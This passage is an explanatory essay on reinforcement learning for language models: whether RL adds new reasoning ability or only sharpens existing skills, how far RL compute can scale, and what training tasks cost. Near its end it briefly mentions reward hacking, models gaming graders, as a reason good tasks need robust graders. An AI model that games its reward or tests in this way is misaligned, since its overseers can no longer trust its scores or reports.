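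The methods changed how the model behaved in training. With hints, for instance, the share of the setup's claims that appeared in its attempts rose from 55% to 92%. But none of the improvements clearly carried over to new problems. In another test, repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised the pass rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but scores on other hard problems did not change.

These results have limits. Yang worked alone, and language models did most of the reading of derivations. Yang did only one short training run for each way of supplying the setup, which could have missed a small benefit. Eight attempts are also few for judging what a model can't do, although problems that only one model solved got more attempts.

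The definition of reach is also strict, because it excludes problems on which the starting model never succeeded but ran out of tokens at least once. Counting those as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL's second version but make little difference for most of the others. Reach was higher in four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters than in any smaller one. Part of that difference came from the answer checker, which rejected right answers in unusual forms more often for larger models. Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with size.

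### One training example and random rewards

Earlier experiments that Yang cites also suggest that much of the gain from reward training comes from habits the model already has. In some, training on a single example produced most of the gain from a full data set. In others, rewards unrelated to correctness produced much of the gain that accurate rewards did.

A single problem contains too little mathematics to teach a model how to solve hundreds of others, but it could teach the model to work more carefully, to stop in time or to put its answer where the grader looks. When rewards are random, right and wrong attempts receive the same reward on average, so the rewards provide no information about which method works. Any improvement must therefore come from something already in the model.

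However, these effects may depend on the model family. The large gain from random rewards mentioned earlier came from a Qwen model, and Qwen also tolerated reversed rewards far better than Llama did. Someone who saw only the Qwen results might conclude that rewards hardly matter.

Whether RL produces new solutions may also depend on the model family. When Wu and colleagues tested OLMo-2-1B, a small model from a different family, about 10% of the problems it solved after RL were ones it hadn't solved before, compared with at most 2% for the six main models in their study. But they gave OLMo only 256 attempts per problem, and fewer attempts make it easier for a problem to count as new. OLMo also lost 104 problems while gaining 83. The narrowing isn't limited to one family, since Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross for both Llama and Qwen.

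The experiments with random rewards show that a rise in pass@1 is weak evidence of learning, though accurate rewards may still teach a model something. Additional problems can also help, despite the one-example result. Zeng and colleagues' models kept getting better at unfamiliar problems as the variety of their training problems grew.

### Larger models, earlier starts and agents

The largest published test uses a trillion-parameter model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), a team from Ant Group and Chinese universities, applied RL directly to the base model and tracked pass@1024 early in training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that RL first leads the model to solutions and then makes it produce them reliably, so both sides of the debate describe a real stage of training.

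This is the best evidence that narrowing isn't universal, but it isn't conclusive. After the first stage of RL, the model solved 89% of AIME 2024 on a single attempt. A score based on 1,024 attempts would have almost no room to rise, so a plateau would be weak evidence of what the model could still learn. The early rise may also come partly from longer answers, because the developers raised the token limit in stages from 4,000 to 64,000. Tang and colleagues add that RL can't supply concepts missing from pre-training, which is plausible, but they don't test it directly.

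A model's training before RL also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained the same partly pre-trained model in two ways and tested it on grade-school problems. RL straight after pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RL after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. A model that hasn't yet learned from worked solutions may have more left to discover. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models in mathematics and still saw the curves cross, usually at larger values of k.

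Reward training can add ability in agents that use tools. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of steps a model could take with its tools. The RL-trained agent's advantage over its base model grew with more attempts instead of disappearing. Fine-tuning on matched data reduced what the agent could solve, which suggests that the gain came from the agent's own exploration rather than the data.

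On factual recall, by contrast, RL made facts that the model already held easier to retrieve. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on general-knowledge questions and found that RL gave a large advantage with up to 64 attempts, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. A model can't work out an obscure name or date by trying different approaches, whereas an agent that tries a new sequence of commands gets new information from its tools.

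### When a rare success counts as ability

Part of the disagreement is about what "ability" means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that randomly chosen tokens would form a correct answer given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether a model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

For a user, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in two is a new ability. Someone with a proof checker could get the same answer from the base model with about 500 times as many attempts on average, but someone who wants legal advice has no way to pick out the one good answer among 1,000.

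Yang's results limit how far this defence of RL applies. A starting model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight of Yang's attempts more than 99% of the time, so such a large improvement would normally count as reach if the attempts finished. But reach was small in all 20 models. In mathematics and physics, at least, most of their gains came on problems that the starting model already solved fairly often or hadn't had enough tokens to finish.

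Long tasks are different because small gains in reliability at each step multiply. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. At 97% per step, it succeeds more than half the time. The base model could do every step, but it almost never completed the whole task. This may partly explain why Zhai and Shao saw agents widen their lead over their base models.

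Even if the base model limits what training can achieve, the trained models in these studies were far below that limit. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On new problems similar to the training set, the gap was at least 42.6 points for every algorithm. Some of the gap comes from lucky guesses, which no training could make reliable. The rest is room for improvement, so more or better-chosen problems could still help without teaching the model anything new.

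It is unknown whether frontier models behave the same way. Most evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading laboratories don't publish the problems, base models and intermediate versions that outsiders would need to repeat these tests. Their training runs may also include far more varied tasks and more tool use, the conditions under which RL has found the most new solutions.

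### Raising the ceiling with outside help

The base model's limits also matter less if someone can show the model a solution it would never have found. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. Their method has three stages:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
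2. A stronger model writes structured solutions to 20 problems, ten that the student rarely solves and ten just beyond its reach. The student learns from these by fine-tuning.
3. Ordinary RL follows, on a range of problems that includes hard ones.

After three rounds, pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems averaged 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RL left it 0.5 points below them. Some of the gain could come from more varied guesses, since 256 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. But the models also improved at pass@1, which guessing wouldn't explain.

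Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same collection of mathematics problems for both. On all six tests, fine-tuning on worked solutions kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts, while RL reduced it on four. On Minerva, the model trained with RL solved more problems with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model solved more with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%).

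Outside help doesn't always work. In Yang's experiment, the teacher's derivations led to worse results on new physics problems than ordinary RL did. But Yang's runs were very short, and Cai and colleagues worked in mathematics, where methods may carry over more easily from one problem to the next.

Cai and colleagues' method, like Supervised Reinforcement Learning, relies on a stronger model, which a frontier developer doesn't have, but it needs very few solutions. On the present evidence, a few dozen solutions to problems slightly too hard for a model may do more to extend what it can solve than thousands of extra problems that it already solves half the time.

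## What the limits imply for scaling predictions

Forecasts of progress in AI reasoning usually start from computing power, because its growth is easier to measure than the supply of good problems or the quality of rewards. Such a forecast can correctly predict how much computing power developers will use but misjudge how much models will learn from it.

### When RL catches up with pre-training

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis asked how long developers could keep expanding RL as fast as OpenAI did between o1 and o3, a tenfold increase in about four months. It counts computing power in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Few developers had disclosed how much of that was RL, but Epoch AI gives estimates for three models:

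| Model | FLOP used for RL | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |

The R1 figure is an outside estimate and may be too high, since the GPU hours DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero were less than 4% of those for pre-training. The other two models are weak evidence about frontier models because their developers first fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other models, so they could do well with very little RL.

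RL compute would have to grow about 170-fold, or a little over two tenfold increases, to get from R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP to 10²⁶. At one tenfold increase every three to five months, that would take roughly seven to eleven months, which is why Epoch AI expected RL to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year.

After that, RL could grow only as fast as training as a whole, or about 4x a year, down from tenfold every four months, or 1,000x a year. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's published curves suggest that, in mathematics and coding, each tenfold increase in RL adds roughly the same amount to a model's score. RL would go through only 0.6 of a tenfold increase each year instead of three, so the yearly gain from extra RL computing power would fall by about 80%. Epoch AI concluded that progress in reasoning models might slow down.

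This calculation covers only processors. Epoch AI treated a shortage of suitable problems as a separate risk that could stall scaling earlier. It also said that nobody knew how well reasoning training would carry over to subjects without clear answers.

A shortage of problems might not change when RL catches up. A laboratory could use 160 times as much computing power on the same problems by making attempts eight times as long, making four times as many per visit, and visiting each problem five times as often. Its use of computing power would follow Epoch AI's curve, but its model might learn much less than the curve suggests.

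### Ord's comparison of training and thinking time

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, published a more pessimistic analysis in October 2025. *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two ways to use extra computing power: more RL before a model's release, and longer chains of thought whenever someone uses it. The second is called inference scaling, since inference means running a finished model.

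OpenAI had published a pair of charts with o1 that plotted accuracy on AIME problems against each kind of computing power. Ord read these changes from them:

| What grew 100-fold | Change in accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | about 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| RL | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |

Ord treats each tenfold increase in RL compute as adding 15 percentage points, half the gain from a tenfold increase in inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% then takes four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 10,000x more, compared with 100x more inference compute.

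Small differences in reading the charts can change the 10,000x figure substantially. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, the same gain in accuracy takes about 4,300x as much RL. A later OpenAI chart, which covers both o1 and o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL grows 10,000-fold, and that slope implies about 7,400x. All three figures support Ord's main point that each tenfold increase in RL improved accuracy much less than a tenfold increase in inference did.

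He also argues that much of RL's benefit comes from enabling inference scaling. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its probable predecessor and found that RL gave a modest improvement when their chains of thought were the same length. RL also let the model use chains about 30 times as long effectively, which improved its scores much more. The developer pays for RL once, but the longer chains add to the cost of every use.

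RL was still a bargain at first because it was such a small part of training. If pre-training costs 1 unit and RL costs s, the total is 1 + s. Multiplying RL by ten then has these effects:

| RL before, as a share of pre-training | Total before | Total after | Total cost grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2x |

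The first row is Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3. The third row matches where xAI seems to have been by July 2025, when a chart in its launch video for Grok 4 showed about as much computing power for RL as for pre-training. If the chart is accurate, at least one developer reached this point within the year Epoch AI had allowed. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the same point.

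He estimates that RL had grown about a million-fold by then while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000, even if pre-training stayed the same size. In his October essay, he therefore expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from cheap RL. A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord allowed for "another jump or two" from scaling RL a further 10x or 100x.

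Ord also estimates how much more RL would match one step in the sequence from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Each step took about 100x more pre-training. Older research suggests that 100x more training is worth about 1,000x more inference. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he arrives at 1,000,000x more RL.

This estimate is much weaker than the reading of the charts, because the last step squares any error in the one before. If 100x more training were worth 300x more inference instead of 1,000x, the estimate would be 90,000x more RL, which would still be very expensive but is less than a tenth of Ord's figure.

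### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Ord connects these weak returns to how little a model can learn from a single score. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For an attempt that succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries at most:

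H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A result that everyone expects carries little information. At a pass rate of 2%, most scores are failures that tell the model almost nothing new. The rare passes carry about 5.6 bits each, but there are so few of them that the average is only 0.14 bits:

| Pass rate | Most bits per attempt | Most bits per million tokens, with 10,000-token attempts |
|---|---|---|
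| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 |

Ord estimates that a model near the end of pre-training can still get about 3 bits from each token, or 3 million bits per million tokens. That is 30,000 times as much as RL provides at a 50% pass rate and about 210,000 times as much as at a 2% pass rate. If one attempt at a long task takes a million tokens, RL provides at most 1 bit for the whole attempt.

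Problems and rewards both affect these figures. Replacing problems that a model solves 2% of the time with ones it solves half the time raises the maximum about sevenfold, with no extra processors. Grading errors lower the maximum. If the grader also accepts 3% of wrong attempts, the score on a problem the model solves 2% of the time carries at most 0.09 bits about whether the attempt was right, down from 0.14. A reliable score for partial success would carry more information than a pass or fail, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

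The number of bits is a poor measure of their value. Pass-or-fail scores for R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million attempts could have given it at most about 0.7 megabytes of information, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold. Ord accepts that the argument gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and that much pre-training text is of little use for any particular task.

### Replies to Ord

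A reader commenting on *How well does RL scale?*, a repost of Ord's October essay, pointed out that RL's shallow slope can't be explained by a constant disadvantage relative to pre-training. Suppose RL needs 10,000 times as much computing power as pre-training to reach any given level of ability. Each tenfold increase in computing power would still bring the same gain as in pre-training, so the RL curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The slope is shallower only if this factor grows during training. Ord agreed that his information argument didn't fully explain the charts.

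Longer attempts could make the disadvantage grow. Ord noted that R1-Zero's attempts lengthened roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing power grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in computing power then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope on a chart like OpenAI's.

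The same reader suggested that overfitting to a limited set of problems also flattens the curve. While RL was cheap, developers could add computing power more easily than new problems. Once RL becomes expensive, collecting problems becomes a better use of money, and the slope should move back towards that of pre-training. The reader guessed that a gain requiring 100x more pre-training would then require 1,000x to 10,000x more RL, instead of Ord's 1,000,000x. This is only a guess, but it makes problem supply central to the forecast, because Ord's charts can't separate the effect of RL in general from the effect of repeating the problems OpenAI had at the time.

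Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also doubts the 10,000x figure. It objects that Ord read slopes from a few data points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord partly answers this in his November version with a labelled copy of the o1 chart, which confirms that both axes span a factor of 100. But both RL curves still come from one company and one kind of mathematics contest. Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 covers other subjects, but it assumes a tenfold increase in RL that OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

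Epoch AI adds that better methods can make the curve steeper, and that much of the improvement since o3 has probably come from better and more varied tasks.

It also questions how long high inference costs will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold when scaled to a full year. Epoch AI puts the general decline in cost at very roughly 5–10x a year. At that rate, it would take between three and a little over four years for 1,000 times as much inference to cost what the original amount did. Until then, people who want the best available model would still have to pay the higher price.

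### Fitting a curve to a training run

Khatri and colleagues made a narrower kind of prediction. They used the early part of a training run to forecast the rest of it. Their training method, ScaleRL, comes with this formula for the score R after an amount C of computing power:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The formula produces an S-shaped curve when computing power is on a logarithmic scale:

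- R₀ is the score before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the run approaches with unlimited computing power.
- C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, and its curve has a C_mid of 4,000 GPU hours. The table shows how the score changes with different values of A and B:

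| GPU hours | A = 60%, B = 1 | A = 60%, B = 2 | A = 70%, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| 4,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 16,000 | 54.0% | 58.2% | 62.0% |
| 64,000 | 58.2% | 59.9% | 67.6% |
| 256,000 | 59.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |

A larger B gets the model close to its ceiling sooner, but only a larger A raises that ceiling. In the first column, going from 4,000 to 16,000 GPU hours adds 9 points, while going from 64,000 to 256,000 adds little more than 1. Extending a straight line through only the first three rows would give 72% at 256,000 GPU hours.

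Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on a run of 100,000 GPU hours with an 8-billion-parameter model. They kept 1,000 mathematics problems out of training and measured the model's average pass rate on them every 100 steps. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours, leaving out the very beginning, and it closely predicted the later measurements. This also worked for a larger model, where they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU hours and extended it to 45,000.

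These are good results, but predicting the second half of a run is a fairly easy test. In the first column's example, doubling the run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU hours adds only about 1 point. Repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by about 2 points either way, so a forecast of no gain at all could still look accurate.

The ceiling also depends on the developer's choices. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Longer attempts, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. Dropping each problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time raised it as well, which suggests that the choice of problems matters even within one collection.

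Even a finished RL run may yield a better model than its best saved version. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reused the weight changes recorded during RL to build new versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and a 7-billion-parameter coding model, without further training. In the runs it examined from two model families, the new versions scored higher than every saved version from the original runs.

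Khatri and colleagues state the formula for a fixed model and fixed training data. It can predict what happens when a laboratory keeps training the same model on the same problems, but not what would happen with twice as many problems, because A might change. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article on the study, identifies this as one of the study's main gaps and warns that a lack of harder data may soon limit open research on stronger models.

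The training data came from Polaris-53K, which has about 52,000 problems without the 1,000 used for testing. The run lasted 7,400 steps, and the paper describes its batch size as 2,048 prompts. If each step used 2,048 problems, the run used each problem roughly 290 times, for a total of about 15 million uses. However, the paper elsewhere uses "batch size" for the number of attempts. If 2,048 is the number of attempts, with 16 for each problem, the run used each problem about 18 times, for a total of about 950,000 uses. Both per-problem figures are averages, and the run used problems that stayed hard more often because the method dropped the easy ones.

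Eighteen visits would be within the 25 that Tan and colleagues found harmless for a model of similar size, while 290 would be far beyond the 100 that led to overfitting. The model kept improving on the held-out problems, so either the lower figure is right or a larger and better-managed collection can be repeated many more times without overfitting. This uncertainty matters for forecasts because the lower figure would mean the run shows RL scaling smoothly while its problems have been repeated relatively little, whereas the higher figure would show that a developer needs far fewer new problems than Tan and colleagues' results suggest.

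### Scaling laws that count problems

A forecast that allows for new problems needs a formula in which their number can change. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, fitted one for models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters that use tools. They count three things separately: tasks, environments, and the attempts a model makes at each combination of the two. Leaving out a correction for how these interact, the formula for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code is:

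L = L∞ + a·T^(−0.26) + b·E^(−0.41) + c·K^(−0.11)

L is minus the logarithm of the success rate, so a lower L is better. T is the number of tasks, E the number of environments and K the number of attempts per combination. L∞ is the part that more data can't remove, and a, b and c set the starting size of each term. The exponents determine how quickly each term shrinks:

| What increases | Reduction in its term from doubling it | Increase needed to halve its term |
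|---|---|---|
| Environments | 25% | 5.4x |
| Tasks | 16% | 14x |
| Attempts | 7% | about 550x |

The researchers found each exponent by varying one quantity over a 32-fold range while holding the others at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 attempts. Environments had the largest exponent and attempts the smallest in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject they tried.

The formula offers another way to understand ScaleRL's ceiling. Suppose L∞ is 0.2 and the terms for environments, tasks and attempts are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. L is then 0.8, which is a success rate of 45% if L uses natural logarithms. Unlimited attempts would remove only the last term, raising the success rate to 50%. Ten times as many tasks and environments, with no extra attempts per combination, would raise it to 59%. A developer who kept training on the original tasks would see the curve level off near 50%,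 although the same model could go higher with new tasks.

The effect of adding environments depends on what counts as a new one. In the mathematics and code experiments, every environment was a variant of one Python tool, differing for example in whether the tool remembered earlier commands. In other experiments, the team could compare such variants with separate software projects, apps or websites. For software repair, eight variants of each of eight projects led to a 26.1% success rate on unfamiliar projects, compared with 18.0% for 64 variants of a single project. Changing only the content, such as setting another fault in the same project, had a much smaller effect. With few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect.

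He and colleagues then used the formula to calculate how each input should grow with the total budget. If computing power grows 4x a year, the rate given by Epoch AI, their result implies that a developer should increase environments by about 60% a year, tasks by 45%, model size by 43% and attempts per combination by 20%. On these figures, the number of problems needs to grow steadily, but much more slowly than computing power.

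The team tested the recipe on a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the largest budget used for the fit. The predicted success rate was 51.7%, and the model reached 51.3%. Using nearly the whole budget for extra attempts gave 42.9%. But even this small experiment ran short of structurally different environments. The recipe called for 500, and the team's generator could produce only 384, so they reused 116 of the structures in other settings.

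Applying these growth rates to frontier models would be very speculative, because the largest compute budget was about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, almost 8,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1's reinforcement learning. The exponents also varied by subject, and for software repair the best growth rates for tasks and environments were nearly equal.

In two studies that varied only the number of environments, adding more improved results. In *Agent-World* (2026), scores roughly doubled over the first few hundred environments and were still rising slowly at almost 2,000. *EnvFactory* (2026) found improvements at three model sizes when the number of environments increased from 50 to 75 and then to 85. It describes the smaller second gain as a sign of diminishing returns, but this is weak evidence because the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

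### The record to late 2026

Anyone who expected reasoning progress to slow down soon after RL caught up with pre-training would have been surprised by the following year. Three widely used measures all rose quickly:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (best model, July) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
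| METR's 50% time horizon | 214 minutes (GPT-5, August) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March) |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra records an increase over GPT-5 that works out to about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows no slowdown up to GPT-6 Astra.

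Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports both scores in the table and adds that GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The corrections can't explain most of such a large rise. However, the test can no longer measure progress.

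METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the recent doubling time was probably somewhat longer than 89 days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit, and the series can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed.

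### What the record cannot separate

The record is evidence against an early slowdown in AI progress as a whole, but it reveals little about how much RL contributed. Between releases, a laboratory may change the base model, the problems, the graders, the amount of RL and the length of the model's attempts. To measure the effect of new problems alone, it would have to retrain the older model on the new problems and keep everything else the same. He et al. did this with small models, but no leading laboratory has published such a comparison for frontier models.

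The effects of longer attempts are especially hard to separate from those of better training. According to Ord, METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test collections. A model can therefore reach a longer time horizon by making better decisions, by working productively for longer, or both. Ord expects most of RL's benefit to come when models work for longer, so rising time horizons fit his account and his critics' equally well.

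High benchmark scores may also overstate how broadly models have improved. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that no developer chose, while RL concentrates on the tasks a laboratory has collected. Ord suspects this leads to deep but narrow gains, which would show up most clearly in mathematics and coding, the subjects that developers train and test most. An index built from benchmarks can't show whether the gains are narrow if developers collect training tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

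It is also too early to test Ord's forecast directly, because he allowed for another 10x to 100x of fairly cheap RL after GPT-5. If RL grows 4x a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025, it will be ten times as large in spring 2027 and a hundred times as large near the end of 2028.

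## Whether problems and rewards, rather than compute, set the pace

Since rising benchmark scores can't show which input mattered most, the case that tasks set the pace rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Extra computing power for RL is largely wasted without good new tasks.
2. Developers can't produce good tasks as fast as computing power grows.
3. Nothing else can replace them.

A good task here means a usable problem with a grader that resists reward hacking, so the argument covers rewards as well as problems. If all three premises hold, the supply of good tasks, rather than computing power, limits progress.

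### What extra computing power achieves on old tasks

New tasks can improve a model far more than extra training on old ones. When a small model had nearly stopped improving, Zeng and colleagues' generated problems improved it more than 20 times as much per GPU hour as further training on its old collection did. In experiments by He and colleagues, extra tasks or environments also helped more than extra attempts.

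But the waste sets in gradually, because a model can train on the same collection of tasks many times before it stops improving. Compute is "largely wasted" only once the model has learned nearly all it can from its tasks.

A laboratory can also move processors from RL to pre-training, experiments or serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses one shared pool of processors for all of these. Anthropic says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A shortage of tasks would therefore lower the return on RL without leaving processors idle.

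In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of progress came from later stages of training. But OpenAI would have been adding both tasks and computing power to those stages, so this case doesn't separate their effects.

### Who makes the tasks and what they cost

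Specialised start-ups build many of the environments. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35, nearly all at an early stage, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human labelling and now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the older companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project quickly.

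Laboratories also build tasks themselves, which avoids paying a seller's margin and keeps their training plans secret. Some laboratories work with software companies, which know their own products better than outsiders who build copies.

Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, perhaps to lower prices through competition. They think OpenAI buys from fewer but spends more on data overall. Google already owns widely used programs such as Docs and Sheets, so it has less need to buy copies of them.

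| What a laboratory buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

The last figure comes from a single interviewee. A copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds only $1,000 to the cost of each. A laboratory can also reuse the copy to train later models.

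Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. Shared licences let several laboratories split the cost of the same work, so each can get more tasks than it could afford alone.

Sellers describe quality control as harder than recruitment. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that their work is hard to check. A researcher at a newer laboratory asked how a buyer can be sure that contractors aren't using language models. Another researcher complained that many website copies are hastily generated, full of faults and useless for training.

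Good tasks are probably scarce. Sellers benefit if buyers believe this and will pay for quality, but the researchers who use the tasks also complain about quality, and the audits of software tests found many flawed tasks.

### Why a dearer task can be better value

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) describes a choice between a few carefully made tasks and many cheap generated ones. With a fixed budget, making more tasks means each one is less informative and narrower in scope. The three work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

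Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing power per task assumes that a model visits each task five times and makes 64 attempts per visit. Each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million:

5 × 64 × 0.5 × $15 = $2,400

The computing power therefore costs more than a typical task does. Doubling the price of a $200 task raises the total cost from $2,600 to $2,800, so the dearer task is better value if it teaches the model just 8% more. The calculation changes if training is cheaper:

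| Change in task price | Extra learning needed with $2,400 of computing power per task | Extra learning needed with $100 per task |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to $400 | 8% | 67% |
| $500 to $1,000 | 17% | 83% |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 45% | 95% |

A simple model gives the best price to pay. Suppose that what a model learns from a task grows in proportion to the task's price raised to a power *a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. If the laboratory wants the most learning for its total budget, the best price is:

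best price = K × a / (1 − a)

K is the cost of the computing power used on the task. With K at $2,400 and *a* at 0.5, doubling the price adds 41% to what the model learns, and the best price is also $2,400. If *a* is 0.25, doubling the price adds only 19%, and the best price falls to $800. If *a* is 0.1, doubling adds 7%, and the best price is about $270.

Nobody has published a measurement of *a*, and K is uncertain too. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates K at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's figures imply $7.50 per attempt. Greenblatt still thinks it could be reasonable to spend a similar order of magnitude on making a task as on training with it. Both estimates therefore imply that cheap tasks can cost more overall,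 but they differ on how much a good task is worth.

### The market in 2026

Sales of training data rose quickly in 2026. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. Its average monthly revenue was therefore about 3.4 times that of 2025. About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on.

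Other sellers grew too. Handshake's gross revenue from AI training rose from $550 million a year to nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Inc. Russia, citing a TechCrunch report based on an unnamed source, says that Micro1 took eight months to grow from $100 million a year to $500 million a year.

These figures overstate what the companies keep. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of Mercor's finances, reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. The figures are also a poor measure of environment sales, because the same companies sell human grading and evaluation. However, the mix seems to be moving towards RL. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product manager at Scale AI, which sells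 this work, claims that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

American companies also supply Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates these sales at roughly half a billion dollars and names at least nine American sellers. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the estimate covers a year's spending by the six largest Chinese laboratories on data services of all kinds. Nobody has given a separate figure for environments.

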